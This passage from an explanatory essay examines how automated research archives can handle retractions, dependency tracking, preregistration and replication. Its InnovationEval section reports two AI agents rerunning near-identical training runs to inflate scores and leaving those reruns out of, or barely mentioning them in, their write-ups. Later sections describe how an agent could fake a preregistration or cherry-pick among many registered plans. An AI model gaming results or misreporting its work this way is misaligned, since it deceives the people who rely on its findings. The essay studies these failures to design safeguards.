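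The distorted results also reached doctors. Xu and colleagues found 157 clinical guideline documents that drew on 68 reviews whose conclusions changed substantially. This count may overstate the harm, because a guideline can cite a review without using the affected result, as one guideline did with the nausea comparison.

Of the 847 reviews that included retracted trials, 38% were published after at least one of the retractions. Their authors could have avoided the problem by checking each trial's status. The other 62% were published before any of the retractions, so only a later warning could have helped. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites a finding that only 5% of reviews correct themselves after a retraction. Cochrane, which publishes many medical reviews, now routinely looks for those that rely on retracted papers, according to Retraction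 Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers*. A store of agents' findings also needs both a status check when an agent searches and a way to find everything that already depends on a withdrawn result.

### Working out what still stands

Computer scientists developed methods for this long before language models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, trace them to two systems. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a system that stores the justifications for each belief, meaning the other beliefs it rests on. When a belief loses its last valid justification, the system withdraws it and re-examines the beliefs that depended on it. Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986) describes a system that labels each belief with its support sets, the alternative sets of starting assumptions that would support it. A belief survives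 as long as at least one of its support sets contains no withdrawn assumptions.

Suppose claim C is that a new prompting method beats an old one. A and B, the accuracies of the new and old methods, together support C. So does D alone, a separate study that compared both methods on new problems. Claim E, an estimate of how much money the new method would save, rests only on C. Claim F, a recommendation to use the new method, rests on either C or G, a separate finding that the new method is faster.

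| Claim | Support sets | If A is withdrawn | If A and D are withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | {A, B} or {D} | Stands | Falls |
| E | {A, B} or {D} | Stands | Falls |
| F | {A, B}, {D} or {G} | Stands | Stands |

Many databases keep only a flat list of sources, which for C would be A, B and D. The list doesn't show which sources are enough to support C, so a cautious policy would be to delete C whenever any of them is withdrawn. If each has an independent 10% chance of being withdrawn, C would be deleted 27.1% of the time (1 − 0.9³). C loses its support only 1.9% of the time, because D and at least one of A and B have to be withdrawn (0.1 × 0.19). About 93% of the deletions would be unnecessary.

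Support sets protect a finding less when they overlap. If the separate study D had reused the old method's accuracy from B, C's support sets would be {A, B} and {B, D}. C would lose its support if B was withdrawn, or if both A and D were. The chance of this is 10.9% (1 − 0.9 × 0.99), nearly six times as high as before.

Findings can also support each other in a circle. Suppose finding P rests on experiment X, and finding Q rests on P. The agent that wrote P later adds Q as a second line of support for P. Then someone withdraws X. A program that keeps any finding with at least one supporting finding still in the store would keep both P and Q, although no experiment supports either.

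To avoid this, the program can start by treating every finding as unsupported. It first accepts findings that rest directly on surviving evidence, then findings that rest on those, and continues until it can add no more. P and Q each need the other to be accepted first, so neither is accepted. Labels that trace support back to the original evidence give the same result, because the only support set for P and Q is then {X}. Agents could easily create such circles by updating old papers to cite newer ones as confirmation.

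Complete labels can get very long. If a claim needs ten findings, and each has two separate support sets, there can be 1,024 combinations (2¹⁰). One option is to store only some of them. This is safe in one respect, because leaving out a valid support set never makes a claim look better supported than it is, though it can make the claim look less well supported.

Support sets are also too simple for results that depend on each piece of evidence to some degree. If one of the twenty trials in a meta-analysis is withdrawn, the conclusion may still hold, but the estimate will change. Xu and colleagues relied on 60 trained student volunteers to extract the data for their recalculations. If an archive held the original code and data, software could rerun the analysis without the withdrawn trial.

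### Cleaning up after 61 retractions

Truth maintenance works only if the recorded justifications are correct. Older systems got their justifications from programs that followed fixed rules, but a language model can draw a conclusion without recording what it relied on. *Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026) tests whether a model can write its own justifications accurately enough for truth maintenance.

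Choudhary had Claude Sonnet build a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, from the abstracts of 300 cancer papers, including 61 that journals had retracted. The graph contained claims taken directly from abstracts, decisions that two names meant the same thing (merges), links inferred using logical rules, and summaries of related topics.

Current systems usually delete only the claims that came directly from a retracted source. Before any deletion, 32.2% of 300 test searches returned at least one item that should have been removed. Deleting only the direct claims reduced this to 28.0%. Most of the contamination was in inferred links and summaries, which did not mention the retracted papers.

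Choudhary also rebuilt the graph without the retracted abstracts and compared it with the original. The two graphs differed in 6,248 items. But two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items and had no summaries in common, because the model worded and organized things differently each time. A rebuild would still remove the retracted sources, but it would also replace thousands of unrelated items, and nobody could tell from the comparison which changes were due to the retractions. This problem doesn't affect a statistical analysis whose code gives the same output every time.

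Choudhary's system, PolyGraph, has the model write a receipt whenever it creates an item. The receipt lists up to eight support sets. When someone withdraws a source, software checks whether any of an item's support sets is still intact. This check needed no language model and took at most 21 milliseconds for the whole graph.

To test the receipts, Choudhary removed the withdrawn evidence and asked the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. An item counted as supported if at least four answers were yes, and as unsupported if at most one was. Choudhary left out the few items in between. The tests covered the real retractions and a second case in which every statement using a particular kind of relation was withdrawn.

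| Receipt | Correct after the paper retractions | Correct after the relation was withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| One per merge | 68% | 85% |
| One per summary | 33% | 36% |
| One per sentence of a summary | 100% | 88% |

When the receipt for a summary was wrong, the software always kept material that had lost its support. For example, a summary's first sentence might rest on one paper and its second on another. The original receipt listed the two papers as alternatives, so the software treated either one as enough to support the whole summary. If one paper was retracted, the software kept the whole summary, including the sentence that had lost its only source.

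With a receipt for each sentence, the system could remove only the unsupported sentences and keep 33 of the 35 affected summaries. This is a good reason for a store to record support for each finding instead of each paper. However, when the model had to justify each sentence, the summaries went from 181 sentences averaging 16 words to 857 averaging seven, and shorter claims are easier to justify.

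The problem is real, but how common it is varies a lot. The 33% figure comes from only six summaries. In ten further tests with randomly chosen retractions, 41% of 109 receipts for whole summaries were wrong. When Choudhary used Claude Opus 5.5 to build the graph, the share was 8% for the real retractions and 50% for the withdrawn relation.

Although the receipts were imperfect, relying on all of them after the real retractions cut contaminated searches from 28.0% to 0.8%. Ignoring the receipts for whole summaries and instead deleting every affected summary cut the figure to 0.4%. The unreliable receipts did little harm because only 59 of the graph's 24,381 items were summaries. They could do much more harm in an archive of research reports, which often combine many sources.

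Choudhary's test can also mislead because a model might reach the same conclusion from something it learned in training, even if none of the surviving papers supports it. If the retracted paper was in the training data, the model could be repeating the claim the journal withdrew. A person comparing the conclusion with the surviving papers could catch this, but Choudhary has not run such a check.

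### When the warning is about something else

An agent can also rely on a result without knowing that a warning applies to it. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. An agent checks a library that uses an AI model signed with a digital key, and records that the library passed. In a later conversation, a user mentions that someone has revoked the key. When the agent decides whether to publish the library, it searches for the library, not the key, and finds only the record that it passed.

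In simulated histories like this one, agents with an ordinary memory published 62% of the items that depended on something that had failed. Wang and colleagues reduced this to 0.3%, or four of 1,364 cases, with a system called Tether. Whenever an agent checks something, Tether records the exact versions of whatever the result depends on. When the agent later looks up the result, Tether follows those dependencies through the whole memory. If any of them has failed, Tether shows the result as unsettled instead of passed, and the agent has to check it again.

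A simpler method, which marks every earlier result as unsettled after any failure, was equally safe but needed 32% more checks. The difference would probably be larger in a busy research archive. If somebody withdrew a finding every day, this method would make agents recheck almost everything they used.

Tether works well only when its links are complete. In the main tests, users described the dependencies in the same message that asked for a check, so the system recorded nearly all of them. Agents published 9.4% of the items that should have failed when users described the dependencies in an earlier conversation, and 22.1% when the description came later. Across these tests, agents published one of 370 such items when the chain of links was complete, but 40 of 81 when a link was missing. A research agent should therefore record dependencies when it enters a finding, while it still has the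 sources available.

Tether also requires everything a result depends on to pass. This makes sense for a signing key, but a scientific claim can still hold without one study if another supports it. If a research archive used Tether without alternative support sets, it would mark claim C as unsettled when someone withdrew A, even though D alone was enough to support C.

### If nobody recorded the dependency

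Agents sometimes have to work out afterwards which results depended on which. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that leave a team and return after the others have changed its plans. Suppose an agent's notes recommend a particular train, but the team has since changed the destination. If nobody has said that the recommendation is out of date, the returning agent has to work that out itself.

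TRACE first looks for changes that might affect the agent's notes. It then uses a language model to check whether each one does. On a test of implied changes like the train example, TRACE scored 52% with a Qwen model, compared with 30% for the best of five simpler methods. With Gemini 3 Flash, the scores were 89% and 70%.

Because of its extra judgments, TRACE used about 2.3 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) as the simpler methods. It had no consistent advantage when updates stated directly what they replaced. Its score in one group of tests also fell from 73% to 43% when the agent had been away for longer. An archive can accumulate years of changes, so working out missing dependencies later looks like a poor substitute for recording them.

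Xiong and colleagues also tested agents whose old notes were still valid in half the cases and outdated in the rest. Restoring all the notes brought back the outdated information, while erasing them discarded the valid information. TRACE kept 93% to 98% of the valid information and rejected at least 98% of the outdated information. With two of the three models, however, agents that started with no notes answered slightly more questions correctly than TRACE did. Measuring only final answers can therefore hide how much valid work a system discards.

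### Models can give up too easily

It is risky for a store to skip this record-keeping and just tell an agent that a source has been withdrawn, then ask whether the agent's conclusion still holds. Park, Lim and Choi (2026) show why in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* They told ten language models to choose a priority candidate if there was one, and otherwise the candidate with the highest score. In one example, candidate B had both priority and the highest score, so B was still the right choice after the researchers withdrew its priority.

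The models all chose correctly at first. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the correct answer changed, but only 46.7% of the time when it stayed the same. They often rejected a conclusion because one of the reasons for it had been withdrawn.

Asking the models to reason briefly before answering raised the figure from 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling them to consider the remaining evidence helped much less. Park and colleagues also trained five models on similar examples, and all five reached about 99%, but the improvement carried over only modestly to other kinds of problem. These were fairly small open-weight models, and the strongest current models would probably do better on such a simple task. On questions about where people and objects had moved, the models were more likely to keep an answer that should have changed than to give one up too easily.

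PolyGraph's summary receipts had the opposite fault: they kept conclusions that had lost their support. The difference may come from when the model made its judgment. Claude had claimed in advance that several sources were each sufficient, whereas the models in the candidate test had just read that their original reason no longer applied and could still see the withdrawn statement. Giving the surviving evidence to a fresh agent that hasn't seen the withdrawn source may be better, but neither study compared these two approaches directly.

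### What the systems assume

The systems differ most in how they obtain dependencies. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract them from each message in a conversation. Ordinary software then finds everything that depends on a withdrawn statement. This search took less than a microsecond after 2,000 messages, which leaves extracting the right dependencies as the hard part.

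| System | Source of the dependencies | Can a conclusion survive on other support? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGraph | The model that creates each item | Yes | The model lists support that is not sufficient |
| Tether | A model that reads each conversation | No | A missing link leaves an old result in use |
| PACMI | People supply them | No | Unknown, because the tests used only correct links |
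| TRACE | Existing links, plus a model's later judgment | It has no separate support sets | The model overlooks an implied dependency |
| Grounded Continuation | A model that reads each message | Only if the other support has its own record | The model extracts the wrong links |

PACMI provides the cleanest test of what an agent can do when the links are correct. In each of its 100 cases, one memory supported a second, which contributed to a decision, and new information then replaced the first memory. PACMI marked the first memory as superseded, the second as needing verification and the decision as historical. Agents using it answered 99% of questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative.

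Most of that advantage came from a separate step that checked whether a question assumed an outdated fact. Agents made 11 errors in 300 questions when they didn't follow the links and three when they did, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). But each case had only six old memories, and agents nearly always saw the new information even without the links. In an archive with thousands of findings, an agent would be much less likely to come across the correction by luck.

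### Deleting, flagging and rechecking

Agents keep building on unsupported work if too little is deleted, and they have to redo sound work if too much is. In Choudhary's graph, deleting everything linked to a withdrawn source removed all the contamination and lowered recall, the share of useful results that searches returned, by at most 1.6 percentage points. That loss is small, but many of the abstracts covered similar topics. A research archive may have only one finding on a new question, and losing it would matter more.

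The best choice also depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a withdrawal affects one of claim C's sources, and there is a 7% chance that C has lost all its support, as in the earlier example (1.9 / 27.1). If C is unsupported, later projects will waste $600 on it. If the store deletes C unnecessarily, another agent will spend $100 redoing the work. Keeping C has an expected cost of $42 (0.07 × 600), and deleting it has an expected cost of $93 (0.93 × 100). If an agent can determine whether C still has support for $20, rechecking costs less than either. But if C's support sets are on record and accurate, software can do this for almost nothing.

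Flagging has a weakness, since most authors who cite retracted papers don't mention the retraction. But a store can also change its search results. When Tether did this, agents nearly always checked again. A research archive could likewise leave withdrawn findings out of ordinary searches for evidence, and label anything that depended on them as unsettled until an agent had checked it.

The original record should stay available. In PACMI's tests, a method that rewrote old memories answered 42% of questions about the past correctly, compared with 100% for PACMI. If a research store deletes a failed result, another agent may repeat the experiment, make the same mistake and upload the result as new. The record should also include the reason for the withdrawal, so later agents know what to avoid.

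A finding can lose its support and still be true, as the theorems in OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts may be. A store should therefore label such a finding "unsettled", as Tether does, because labeling it "false" could lead agents to rule out an idea that nobody has disproved.

A withdrawal label on a later paper should apply only to the part that depends on the withdrawn finding. For AgentRxiv's PCC+, the label would cover the comparison with the original technique but not PCC+'s own accuracy.

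Working out these labels each time an agent searches is safer than writing them permanently into the affected findings. When Wang and colleagues had Tether save its "unsettled" labels in memory, agents published 2.0% of the items that should have failed, up from 0.3%. The saved labels caused the model that later updated the memory to leave more failed items marked as passed.

Working out labels during a search also makes a mistaken withdrawal easy to undo. AI checkers raise false objections, and one false objection to a widely used baseline could make hundreds of sound comparisons look unsettled. If the store has kept the original findings and their links, someone can reinstate the baseline, and the next search will show the comparisons that depend on it as supported again.

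## Would preregistration work when experiments are automated?

Withdrawing a finding limits the damage after someone notices a mistake. Preregistration is meant to keep one kind of wrong finding out of the store, the result that looks good only because a researcher tried many analyses and reported the best. Researchers who preregister a study make a dated record of their hypotheses and analysis plan before they know the results. Readers can then tell confirmatory results, which come from tests chosen in advance, from exploratory ones, found by looking through the data.

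A registered report adds a review of the plan. *Practical routes to preregistration* describes the format's two stages. At Stage 1, reviewers assess the question and the plan before anyone collects data. If the journal approves them, it promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the agreed methods. At Stage 2, the authors submit the finished paper. They can add exploratory analyses, but they can make only minor changes to the plan, and only with the editor's approval. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

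### What happened when people tried it

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis got a positive result in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

Researchers chose whether to use the registered report format, so registered reports may have differed from ordinary papers from the start. Researchers may choose the format for ideas they doubt or for repeating other people's experiments, and would then get more null results under any rules. But this doesn't explain how the ordinary papers reached 96% positive results. Even if all their hypotheses had been true, studies with 80% power would have supported only about 80% of them. Part of the excess may come from the scoring, which counted partial support as positive. The rest probably reflects selective reporting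 or publication.

Parapsychology is a useful check because most scientists believe that extrasensory perception doesn't exist and that positive results are therefore false. *Registered reports* analyses 60 parapsychology papers from an early experiment with the format. In the ordinary papers, 28.4% of statistical tests were significant (66 of 232), compared with 8.4% in the registered reports (11 of 131), close to the 5% that chance alone would produce.

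Preregistration without a journal's promise to publish has a weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies, excluding registered reports, with ordinary studies on related topics from the same year. The proportion of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The preregistered studies had larger samples (a median of 216 people, compared with 116), but this may be because more careful researchers are more likely to preregister.

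This suggests that much of the benefit of a registered report comes from reviewing the plan and promising to publish, and less from the plan itself. But the comparison could have hidden a difference, because Van den Akker and colleagues counted nearly every result in the ordinary papers, including minor ones, but only the registered hypotheses in the preregistered ones.

Authors also depart from their plans, often without telling readers. *Comparing dream to reality* checked 27 preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science* and found departures in 25, only one of which fully disclosed them. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that four papers, or 28% of the sample, kept to the plan or disclosed every change.

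Changing a plan can be the right decision. Van den Akker and colleagues left some hypotheses out of their planned analysis because including them would have made the comparison unfair. They reported the result with and without those hypotheses, so readers could see that the change didn't affect the conclusion.

Automation might make preregistration easier to enforce, because an AI checker could compare every paper with its plan. But *Comparing dream to reality* found that it was hard to tell what authors had decided in advance, even with the plan available. Agents' plans would have to be specific enough for software to check.

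### Why cheap experiments raise the stakes

Horton and colleagues, quoted in Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), find it hard to see the benefit of preregistration for language models when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. They argue that high costs stop people from searching for a good result, so a commitment makes more sense when each experiment is expensive. Vaccaro replies that low costs make preregistration more necessary, because nothing else discourages the search.

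The arithmetic supports Vaccaro. The table extends the earlier calculation for twenty independent tests of a wrong idea, again assuming that each test has a 5% chance of a false positive.

| Analyses of pure noise | Chance of at least one positive | Cost at $1 and 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $1, 30 seconds |
| 5 | 23% | $5, 2.5 minutes |
| 20 | 64% | $20, 10 minutes |
| 100 | 99.4% | $100, 50 minutes |

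Results from repeated analyses of one dataset tend to be correlated, so the chance of at least one false positive in twenty analyses is usually below the 64% expected if they were independent. Readers can correct for the search if they know how many analyses were run. With twenty, they could require each one to pass a threshold of 0.25% instead of 5%, which brings the overall chance of a false positive back to about 5%. They can't make this correction if an agent reports only the analysis with the best result.

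Selective reporting can also happen with whole papers. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-generated papers to a conference, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections.

### The best of many near-identical runs

Agents searched in this way in InnovationEval. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, with no internet access, and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Humans had invented SDPO recently, and neither Fable nor Sol had seen it.

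Neither agent came close to SDPO. Both repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation could make a useless method look better, and the transcripts show that both recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and only for some metrics, while Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up.

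Picking the best of many runs inflates the score even when the noise is small. If otherwise identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of twenty will score about 1.9 points above the average run.

Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous assessment, and 15% when Owen and Bye counted only the part that was within the rules and compared scores after similar training times. Sol's method also slowed training, so the drop from 35% to 15% doesn't measure the effect of the reruns alone. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

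A plan that fixed the number of runs would have shown that the extra runs departed from it, but only if something other than the agent had counted the runs.

### Why a date proves little

An agent could fake a preregistration by running an experiment at 9:00, registering a plan at 9:10 that predicts the result it already has, and running the experiment again at 9:20. If the random seed is fixed, the second run may give exactly the same numbers, and the result will look like a successful prediction. A psychologist would find this harder to hide, because reporting data from 300 volunteers a day after registering the plan will attract suspicion.

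The plan's date may also be unreliable. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) and *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) both rely on their own repositories to date the plan, and both acknowledge this. Anyone who controls a Git repository can set the dates on its commits. An outside registry can reliably show that the plan existed by a certain time, but not that nobody had already run the experiment.

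An agent could also register twenty plans with different predictions and cite only the one whose prediction came true. Human registries partly protect against this. AsPredicted flags near-duplicate submissions, for example, and the Open Science Framework eventually makes registrations public. A registry for agents could go further by showing, next to each result, every plan the same operator had registered on the question.

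### Recording the choices and the pilots

Vaccaro's June 2026 template is for behavioural experiments on AI agents, but research agents make many of the same choices when they test models. The template requires the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the sampling settings, the limits on retries and the rules for excluding unusable answers. If a second model scores the answers, the plan must also include that model's version and prompt.

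Researchers also have to disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts and models they tried. Readers need to know if a researcher tried fifteen prompts before registering one, even though doing so isn't misconduct. This matters most if the registered test reuses the pilot's data, because the test may then repeat a lucky result instead of checking it. Plans can still adapt to what a pilot finds, as long as researchers set the rule for adapting before they run it. For example, a researcher could commit to using harder questions if pilot accuracy is above 90%.

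To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. Depending on the version, language models appeared to have the same bias as people, no bias or the reverse bias. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and present their agreement as a robustness check.

This demonstrates the problem but doesn't test whether the template solves it. Vaccaro accepts that a dishonest researcher can still lie about the pilots or about whether data collection has begun. Agents like those in InnovationEval, which left reruns out of their papers, might also leave them out of a pilot history, so an automatic log would be a better source.

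### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

The other June 2026 proposal makes it impossible to run the study before registering it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) covers research that uses a language model to label data, such as food diaries. Researchers settle their procedure using current models, then register it with precise rules for which future models are eligible. They run the real test on the first eligible model released afterwards.

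Thomas and colleagues tried this on two questions with known answers. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which was presumably none because the reviews predate widely available language models. The other was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two arbitrary days, which should be about half the time. They ran eleven combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, and counted a combination as hacked if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

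Combinations that had hacked one model failed to hack the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (72.7%). Thomas and colleagues also registered their own experiment on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and only one of the seven combinations that had hacked the previous model also hacked it.

The protection fell somewhat when a researcher chose the most promising combination, but it still blocked at least 60% of hacks. True effects also survived. When Thomas and colleagues built real differences into the diary data, tests on the next model detected them about as often as repeat tests on the same model.

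Many of the original hacks were probably luck. Across all the valid results for the diaries, 24% of combinations passed the 53% mark, and those that had passed it on one model passed it on the next only 27% of the time. This doesn't count against the proposal, because a fresh test should remove lucky results. But it suggests that fresh data might work about as well as a fresh model, if the agent had no access to the data beforehand.

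Waiting for a newer model isn't enough, because a researcher who hasn't committed to a plan can search again. Four of the six models released after the registration had at least one combination that hacked them. The method also covers only analyses that a language model carries out. Agents inside an AI company may also be able to use the next model before its release.

### Sealed data and locked plans

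Sealed test data can protect a wider range of experiments. In *When AI Designs AI* (2026), agents submitted predictions on six machine-learning tasks and received only a score, so they couldn't train on the test labels. But an agent that can ask for many scores can still keep adjusting its method and report the highest one.

*AutoMark* (2026) therefore limits how often agents can use its private grader. The agents design watermarks, hidden statistical signals that identify AI-written text. In one run, the first agent had eleven submissions and used ten of them in about four hours on one scheme and its variants. With one submission left, the next eight agents built and tested 15 new schemes on their own before submitting anything. In another run, an agent with four submissions used them all on one scheme, and its last submission was the same code with a new description. Later agents, with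 one submission each, submitted twelve different schemes.

Two runs are not much evidence about how agents behave, but the statistical benefit of a limit doesn't depend on their behaviour. In the earlier example of runs that vary by one point, luck adds an average of about 1.6 points to the best of eleven runs and nothing to a single submission.

Other projects use software to enforce the plan. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the command that starts an experiment will not run if the protocol differs from the registered version. The software saves a record of every run, and departures from the protocol go into a file that researchers can add to but not rewrite. When one part of the experiment kept failing, the researchers wrote down before the fifth attempt that another failure would count as missing data. It failed again, and they reported it as missing.

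*Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) also uses automatic tests to confirm that each experimental condition differs from its comparison only in the intended way. The researchers audited each stage and replayed its decisions exactly before starting the next.

Researchers can easily leave files out of a preregistration lock. The main run in *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, would not start unless 167 files matched their registered versions. But the list did not include the preregistration documents themselves, so the researchers had to record those documents' hashes afterwards.

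These projects show that locks are practical, but none compared locked experiments with unlocked ones to see whether locking made the results more reliable. A lock also controls only the runs that go through it. An agent with its own copy of the code and data could run the study elsewhere and start the locked version once it knew the answer.

### A registered report for agents

A shared store could close that gap by controlling the data and the computing power as well as the plan. The process might work like this:

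1. The agent submits its question, its prediction, the main measure, the number of runs and the program it intends to use. The store attaches a log of the agent's pilot runs.
2. Reviewers running on different models check the plan, with a human reviewer for expensive projects. If they approve it, the store promises to record the result, positive or null.
3. The store then grants the compute and runs the approved program on sealed data. The results go straight into the record without passing through the agent.
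4. The agent writes its paper, and software labels each claim as planned, changed from the plan or exploratory.

Reviewing the plan before an experiment runs can prevent wasted work as well as false positives. The earlier comparison of two prompting methods, with 500 problems each, had only about an 11% chance of detecting a two-point difference. A reviewer could calculate that an 80% chance would require about 7,100 problems per method, and ask for a larger test or a better design before the agent ran the experiment.

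The promise to record the result also deals with unpublished null results, which a plan alone does not. Holding back the sealed data prevents the agent from running the real test early, which a date on the plan can't do.

The reviewers could still approve a bad experiment, especially if they share the agent's blind spots. If the approved program has a bug that inflates every score, the store will still run it and label the result as a planned one. Sealed data also becomes a less reliable test as more agents receive scores on it. The store would therefore need a steady supply of new test problems, which in a field such as biology means new measurements.

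### Would it get in the way of exploration?

Many discoveries start with something nobody planned to look for, and a strict plan could discourage researchers from following it up. In the survey *Registered report*, 54% of psychologists who had never preregistered a study worried about losing flexibility. Vaccaro replies that researchers can explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory. A surprising result becomes more convincing if it survives a preregistered follow-up.

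There is some evidence that registered reports are no less creative than other papers. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as more rigorous and found no difference in novelty or creativity. But they couldn't rate any discoveries that were missed because someone stuck to a plan.

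The reply is mostly right for agents, but the label needs to be more prominent than it does for people. An agent that retrieves a paper may use an exploratory result as if it were confirmed, much as researchers keep citing retracted papers without mentioning the retraction. The store should keep the label in a separate field and show it in every search result, so that an agent looking for established results can filter out the rest.

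Requiring a plan for every run would also be a mistake. An agent that edits a training script hundreds of times is exploring, and reviewing each edit would take more effort than it saved. The agent could search freely on its own data, then register a single test of the winning version on sealed data. *AutoMark* likewise limited scoring only on the private grader, and the agents that had one submission left explored more ideas.

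Delay is a more serious problem. If a researcher had registered on a random day during the period that Thomas and colleagues studied, the median wait for the next eligible model would have been about ten days. At AgentRxiv's average pace, one automated laboratory could write about 180 papers in that time, and some of them might rely on the exploratory result. Waiting makes sense for a claim that many later projects will use as evidence, but not for a small adjustment that the next agent can test in an hour.

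## Which findings should be replicated before others may use them?

Replicating a finding often takes about as much work as the original research, so a shared store can't require it for every finding. Which findings to replicate depends on how much a replication would reveal and how much later work relies on the result.

### What one replication is worth

In the earlier example of 1,000 ideas, 100 of them right, tests with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate gave 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so a positive finding had a 64% chance of being true. Suppose other agents try to replicate all 125 findings with the same error rates. About 64 of the true findings would replicate, but only about two of the false ones would. A finding that replicates is therefore about 97% likely to be true.

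A failed replication is less decisive. About 43 of the false findings fail, but so do 16 of the true ones, so a finding that fails once still has a 27% chance of being true. After two failures, the chance is about 7%.

These figures assume that the original test and the replication go wrong independently. If both agents use the same faulty scoring program, a false result can easily come out positive twice. Suppose shared flaws make half of the false positives replicate. About 22 false findings would then replicate along with the 64 true ones, so a replicated finding would be only about 74% likely to be true. The replication would take as much work as an independent one but add less than a third as much confidence.

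### A rule for choosing

Let *p* be the chance that a finding is wrong, *d* the chance that a replication would reveal this, *L* the cost of the later work that the mistake would waste, and *c* the cost of the replication. On average, replicating saves *p* × *d* × *L*, so it is worth doing when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a finding has a 10% chance of being wrong, a replication would catch 80% of mistakes, and 50 later projects costing $100 each depend on the finding. The expected saving from replicating it is $400 (0.1 × 0.8 × $5,000). If the replication costs $200, the net gain is $200. Each dependent project adds $8 to the expected saving, so the replication pays for itself once more than 25 projects depend on the finding. If each later project cost as much as the replication, 13 projects would be enough.

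*L* should include projects that depend on the finding indirectly, but not projects that only borrowed an idea from it. The value of *d* depends on who does the replication. If the replicating agent has the same blind spots as the author and would catch only 30% of mistakes, the expected saving falls to $150, which is less than the $200 the replication costs.

Checks that take less work than replication also reduce the need for it. If a check before upload removes 80% of the wrong findings, about 2.2% of the remaining findings are wrong, and about 115 projects must depend on a finding before replicating it saves as much work as it takes.

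The rule doesn't account for false alarms. If replications have 80% power, then out of 100 findings with a 10% error rate, eight wrong ones and 18 correct ones will fail to replicate. A store that withdrew every finding after one failure would mostly withdraw correct findings. It could instead replicate those 26 findings again and withdraw only the ones that failed twice. This would reduce the number of correct findings withdrawn from 18 to about four, but it would catch only 64% of all wrong findings and raise the average cost to $252 per finding. The net gain in the example would drop from $200 to $68.

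### When nobody can foresee reuse

*L* is the hardest part of the rule to estimate. Agents choose their projects after reading the store, so a finding's popularity can depend on results that don't exist yet. It can also depend on arbitrary details, such as how well a report's wording matches common searches.

A store could let the first few projects use an unreplicated finding at their own risk, then require a replication before any more projects rely on it. Suppose a store has 1,000 findings, and later projects reuse 20 of them 100 times each, another 100 ten times each, and the other 880 never. The remaining numbers are the same as before.

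| When the store replicates a finding | Replications | Cost | Expected waste avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 1,000 | $200,000 | $24,000 | −$176,000 |
| After 5 reuses, before a sixth | 120 | $24,000 | $19,200 | −$4,800 |
| After 10 reuses, before an eleventh | 20 | $4,000 | $14,400 | $10,400 |
| After 25 reuses, before a 26th | 20 | $4,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| On arrival, but only the 20 most popular | 20 | $4,000 | $16,000 | $12,000 |

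Waiting for ten reuses achieves most of the gain in the last row, which requires perfect foresight. The best threshold depends on the pattern of reuse, which the people running a new store won't know. They can safely start with the break-even point, here 25 reuses, when the expected avoidable waste reaches $200, the price of a replication. If reuse stops there, nobody has paid for an unnecessary replication. If it continues, replicating the finding brings the total cost to $400, compared with $200 under perfect foresight. The expected cost is therefore never more than twice that of perfect foresight, whatever the pattern of reuse. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem, after a skier who must decide when to stop renting and buy without knowing how long the season will last.

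A threshold works less well when many agents start at once. If sixty projects start using a finding on the same afternoon, the count of finished papers that use it will still be zero. The store should therefore count a reuse when a project registers its plan, not when it uploads its results. Projects that only try out an idea from the finding need not wait for the replication.

### More replication or better original studies

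*Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery* (McElreath and Smaldino, 2015) models a research community. In each round, a researcher either tests a new hypothesis or retests a published one chosen at random. Some fraction of new hypotheses are true, and tests have a fixed power and false positive rate. Researchers publish every new positive result but may publish only some of the new null results and some of the replications. Each hypothesis has a tally, which is its published positive results minus its published negative ones. For each tally, the model gives the share of hypotheses that are true.

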